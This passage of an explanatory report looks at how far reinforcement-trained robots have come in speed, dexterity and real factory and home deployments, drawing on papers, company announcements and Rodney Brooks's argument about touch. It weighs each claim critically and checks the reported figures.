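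The company did not time a worker doing any of the three jobs by hand. At 412 rings an hour, the robot took almost nine seconds per ring, while a person could probably move one in two or three. Lifting a tote to chest height took the robot 12.8 seconds on average, and most adults could do it in about three. The results are a large improvement on imitation, but the company has not demonstrated its goal of "superhuman speed".

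Generalist AI told SiliconANGLE (2026) that its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, succeeds more than 99% of the time on several tasks and works almost three times as fast as the best earlier models. The speed comparison is with other robots, not people. RL was only one of several techniques behind the result, according to The Robot Report, and the base model was trained on data from wearable devices on people instead of data from teleoperated robots.

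### Reacting to moving objects

Large models also take time to calculate, so by the time the robot starts a movement, a rolling ball is no longer where it was in the camera image. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) had the large model prepare several options for the next set of movements while the robot carried out the current one. Just before the robot needs them, a small network adjusts each option using the latest image, and a value function picks the best.

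The Stanford group tried the method on four tasks: passing an object between robots, balancing a ball, kicking in table soccer and picking up a moving object. With at most ten minutes of practice data per task and no human corrections, the average success rate rose from 42% to 97%, or from 12.5 successes in 30 trials to 29. This shows that RL can add quick reactions to a model that is too slow on its own. The group did not test a person on these tasks.

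### Better demonstrations without RL

Methods other than RL can also overcome a demonstrator's limits. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that operators almost always failed when controlling the robot remotely, such as carrying a plate of small round tomatoes. An AI coding agent wrote a program that filtered the operator's commands, for example by preventing the plate from tilting too far, and revised it after each session. With the program's help, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts, up from 10% or less.

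Policies trained by imitation on these recordings, with the same filter running, succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. They succeeded far more often than an unaided operator on the same robot, without any RL. Much of that advantage came from removing a handicap of remote control that a person carrying the plate by hand would not have had.

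## How far reinforcement-trained robots have reached everyday work

The espresso and laundry runs in the previous section lasted for hours, and RL-100's juice stand served real customers, but the developers arranged these demonstrations. A factory needs a robot that does its job every day for months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2024 survey by Chen Tang and colleagues, rates methods on a six-level scale by how close they have come to that kind of use.

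| Level | Where the method has worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only in simulation |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | Varied laboratory conditions |
| 3 | Real working conditions of a confined kind |
| 4 | Varied and representative real conditions |
| 5 | Commercial products |

The level depends on where a method has worked, not on how hard the task is or whether a person would do it better. A walking robot that customers can buy reaches level 5 even if it is slow, while the table tennis robot Ace would rank lower because it needs a court equipped with many cameras. The levels are approximate because Tang and colleagues had to rely on what each paper reported, and many papers described only one real-world trial.

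### What had matured by 2024

Walking on four legs was the most mature skill. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had reported using reinforcement learning in their robots' controllers, for work such as industrial inspection and deliveries. Four-legged robots are fairly stable and easy to simulate, and cheap versions let many research groups work on similar hardware. Two-legged walking was less advanced, and most flights using learned policies still took place indoors without obstacles.

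Grasping had reached commercial use mainly in a simple form, in which a network chooses the most promising grasp from a set of candidates and the arm carries it out without further corrections. Ambi Robotics and Covariant reportedly use similar systems to pick orders in warehouses. Grasping that responds to each new camera image, as QT-Opt's did, had not advanced as far commercially. Learned assembly hadn't either, and factories still relied on carefully engineered fixtures and movements.

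Household robots could learn short tasks such as opening a door. Tasks with many steps remained largely unsolved, because a robot that explores at random almost never completes the whole sequence.

### Legged robots on sale

Spot is the clearest case of paid, continuing use. Boston Dynamics credits RL with making the robot more stable and better at recovering from trips and slips. *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company tests a new walking policy in two stages. In simulation, engineers gradually make conditions harder, for example by reducing friction to find the slipperiest floor the robot can cross. They also check that the policy does no worse than the existing controller in hundreds of situations that Spot already handles well. The policy then runs on a fleet of real robots, on stairs, various floors and in simulated weather, for a combined total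 of more than 2,000 hours a week.

Customers' use is harder to measure. The Robot Report gives one figure, for a feature that lets Spot pass through automatic doors. Eighteen trial customers had used it on 2,500 doors, or about 140 each, but these figures don't show how often someone had to rescue the robot.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled the product version of its humanoid, Atlas, with all of that year's deployments already committed. The first fleets were to go to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, and to Google DeepMind, with more customers to follow in early 2027. Orders from an owner and an AI laboratory are weak evidence of demand from ordinary factories. The company forecasts that most customers will see a return on their investment within two years, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for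 warehouses and factory floors*.

Since the survey, learned policies have flown outside their developers' own halls. The Abu Dhabi races took place on courses that outside organisers had built, which would probably count as level 3. A race course is still much simpler to fly through than a street, because large gates mark the route.

### Tablets on a production line

AgiBot has published some of the most detailed figures for a factory robot that uses RL. In November 2025, it announced a pilot at Longcheer Technology, a Chinese company that makes tablets and other devices for well-known brands. AgiBot claimed that the robots practised in the factory and learned new skills within "tens of minutes" (The Robot Report, *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system*, 2025). The company's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, had led the work on HIL-SERL, which needed at least an hour for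 each task.

In April 2026, AgiBot (2026) announced that several of its G2 robots had joined a live production line. The robots pick up tablets, place them in test fixtures and sort the finished from the defective. The company reports up to 310 tablets an hour, a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and a success rate above 99%. It names RL as one of several methods behind the system, alongside validation in simulation.

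At 19 to 20 seconds per tablet, a robot would handle only about 185 an hour, so the figure of 310 presumably covers more than one robot, or cycles that move more than one tablet. At 310 tablets an hour, a 99% success rate would mean about three failures an hour, while the 99.99% that AgiBot has claimed elsewhere would mean about one every 32 hours. The April announcement mentions "minimal human intervention" but doesn't give a rate, and it doesn't compare the robots with the workers who did the job before.

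In late June, eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock for several days on a Longcheer tablet line. The robots had run for just over 140 hours in total. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls this work "prototype validation". That sounds more like an advanced trial than settled production, although AgiBot had announced a mass-production deployment two months earlier. Eight robots is also very few compared with the five million that already work in factories, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026).

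### Robots and workers on the same job

Other factory trials do compare robots with workers, but it's unclear from the published accounts whether the robots were trained with RL. The best result for a robot comes from a line that makes seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds to cut the screw threads in each part, and a robot from PIABOT Robotics took as little as 12.9, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). At that speed, the robot would finish about 40% more parts an hour. But this compares the robot's best time with a worker's typical time.

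Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, is testing humanoids that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for a sewing machine, and they succeed 97% of the time with one type of fabric. In Qianjiang Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成，但老板们已经坐不住了* (2026), Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, put their efficiency at only 20% to 30% of a human worker's. At that rate, a robot running 24 hours a day would do about five to seven hours of a person's work. Aitu still estimates that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, and says garment factories can't recruit enough people.

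In South Carolina, BMW is testing a Figure humanoid robot that moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics manager said that such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In the same article, Ben Armstrong of MIT argues that simpler machines could do many of these repetitive jobs far more cheaply.

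### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had not seen before. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9% of trials, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

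Thirty homes offer the variety that level 4 requires, but the robot fails almost half the time, which is too often to be much help in a household. The result also isn't evidence for RL, because the gain came from data on human behaviour.

Safety is a separate obstacle. Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A humanoid puts a lot of energy into its legs to keep its balance, and if it still falls, a metal leg can hit someone hard. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape has about eight times the mass, so people who feel safe beside a small humanoid may underestimate the danger of a large one.

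### Brooks on touch

Brooks gave this advice in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, whose main argument concerns hands. Brooks writes that Figure and Tesla planned to teach humanoids manual skills mainly from videos of people. He expects this to fail because video leaves out what the hand feels. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

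He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models. But he argues that in each case people already knew how to record the information that matters. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. There is no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.

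A human hand also has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Brooks also thinks people follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go, rather than just reacting to what they sense at each moment, as a policy does. On this view, a robot would have to learn the plan too. The objection applies to RL as well, but it is weaker against policies with a memory, such as the one that controlled OpenAI's hand, and against models such as π0.6 that first write out the next step.

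He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark six months earlier that the problem was "a few-years-away".

### Can practice make up for missing touch?

The match experiment shows how much people rely on their fingertips, but not that the task is impossible without them. The woman did light the match, even though she had not had weeks to practise with numb fingers. One reader of the essay similarly argued that a person who suddenly loses a sense will struggle, but a machine could learn the task from other inputs from the start. Brooks replied that he did not object to other kinds of sensors, only to the plan to rely entirely on ordinary cameras.

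RL is the best reply to Brooks, because a policy that practises can find movements that suit whatever sensors the robot has. HIL-SERL reliably fitted RAM cards with a force sensor in the wrist but no touch sensors in the fingertips, and RL-100 pushed a block into a tight slot without any force or touch sensing. A policy that had only copied videos could not have found out which movements worked on that robot.

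Researchers have also begun to use touch in RL. OpenAI's hand did not use it, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes later hands that use touch, vision or both to rotate many different objects about any axis, in some cases against gravity. These hands learned in simulators with heavy domain randomization. But according to the survey, combining such skills with others was still an open problem, for example picking up a tool and turning it in the hand before using it.

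These results weaken Brooks's case against learned dexterity in general, but not his case against learning from video alone. Each policy does one narrow kind of task, and most use a gripper or a simple tool. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed harder tests that an eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or a robot cleaning peanut butter off its own hand. Holson also points out that folding towels needs precision of only one to three centimetres and no feeling in the fingers. Success at folding towels in Figure's home trials is therefore weak evidence about whether robots need touch.

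Better touch data may come from new recording devices. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove, so that a person's fingers move the robot's fingers, which are about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand records what it touches, and the person feels some of the force through the joints. Such data is still scarce. Spot relies almost entirely on its cameras when it handles objects, according to eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act*.

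### What it costs to train on site

A company that wants robots to practise at work must first define a reward. Factory jobs often have an obvious one, such as whether a tablet is in its test fixture. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a living room is tidy. Many of the successes in the survey depended on detailed rewards that took a lot of engineering.

Someone or something also has to reset the scene between attempts. A production line does this by delivering the next part, but somebody has to unmake a bed before a robot can practise making it again. Walking robots can often reset themselves by getting up after a fall, and one research group used this approach to teach a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes. For most other skills, the survey found no automatic way to reset the scene and keep practice safe, so people had to do both.

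Researchers usually keep practice safe by limiting what the robot may try. In one experiment, a car learned to stay in its lane with a safety driver on board, and its reward was the distance it covered before the driver took over. In another, researchers ran a learned cruise-control policy on 100 cars to smooth traffic, but kept its commands within hand-set limits. Such limits prevent accidents but may also rule out the better movements that RL is supposed to find.

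Practice also wears out the robot. Brooks says nobody has built fingers with joints strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is one reason simple two-finger grippers remain common. Xinhua says the problems of continuous operation include heat, component life, and dust and reflections that confuse the cameras. It also reports that 40 robots at a training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi are expected to provide a little over 90 hours of effective training a day, or just over two hours each.

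A new product may require new training. Teaching a robot a single action can take dozens or even hundreds of hours, according to *Robot, Teach Thyself!* in Communications of the ACM. Suppose a robot that handles 300 parts an hour around the clock stops work for five days to practise, and then handles 400. It has missed 36,000 parts and gains 100 an hour, so it needs another 15 days of nonstop work to catch up. If the product changes every two weeks, the robot won't catch up before the next change. If half an hour of practice were enough, it would catch up in an hour and a half.

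AgiBot's claim that its robots can learn in tens of minutes matters a great deal for factories that change products often. But training is only part of the work. Li Long, Longcheer's head of robotics, said it took four months to bring the G2 into mass production.
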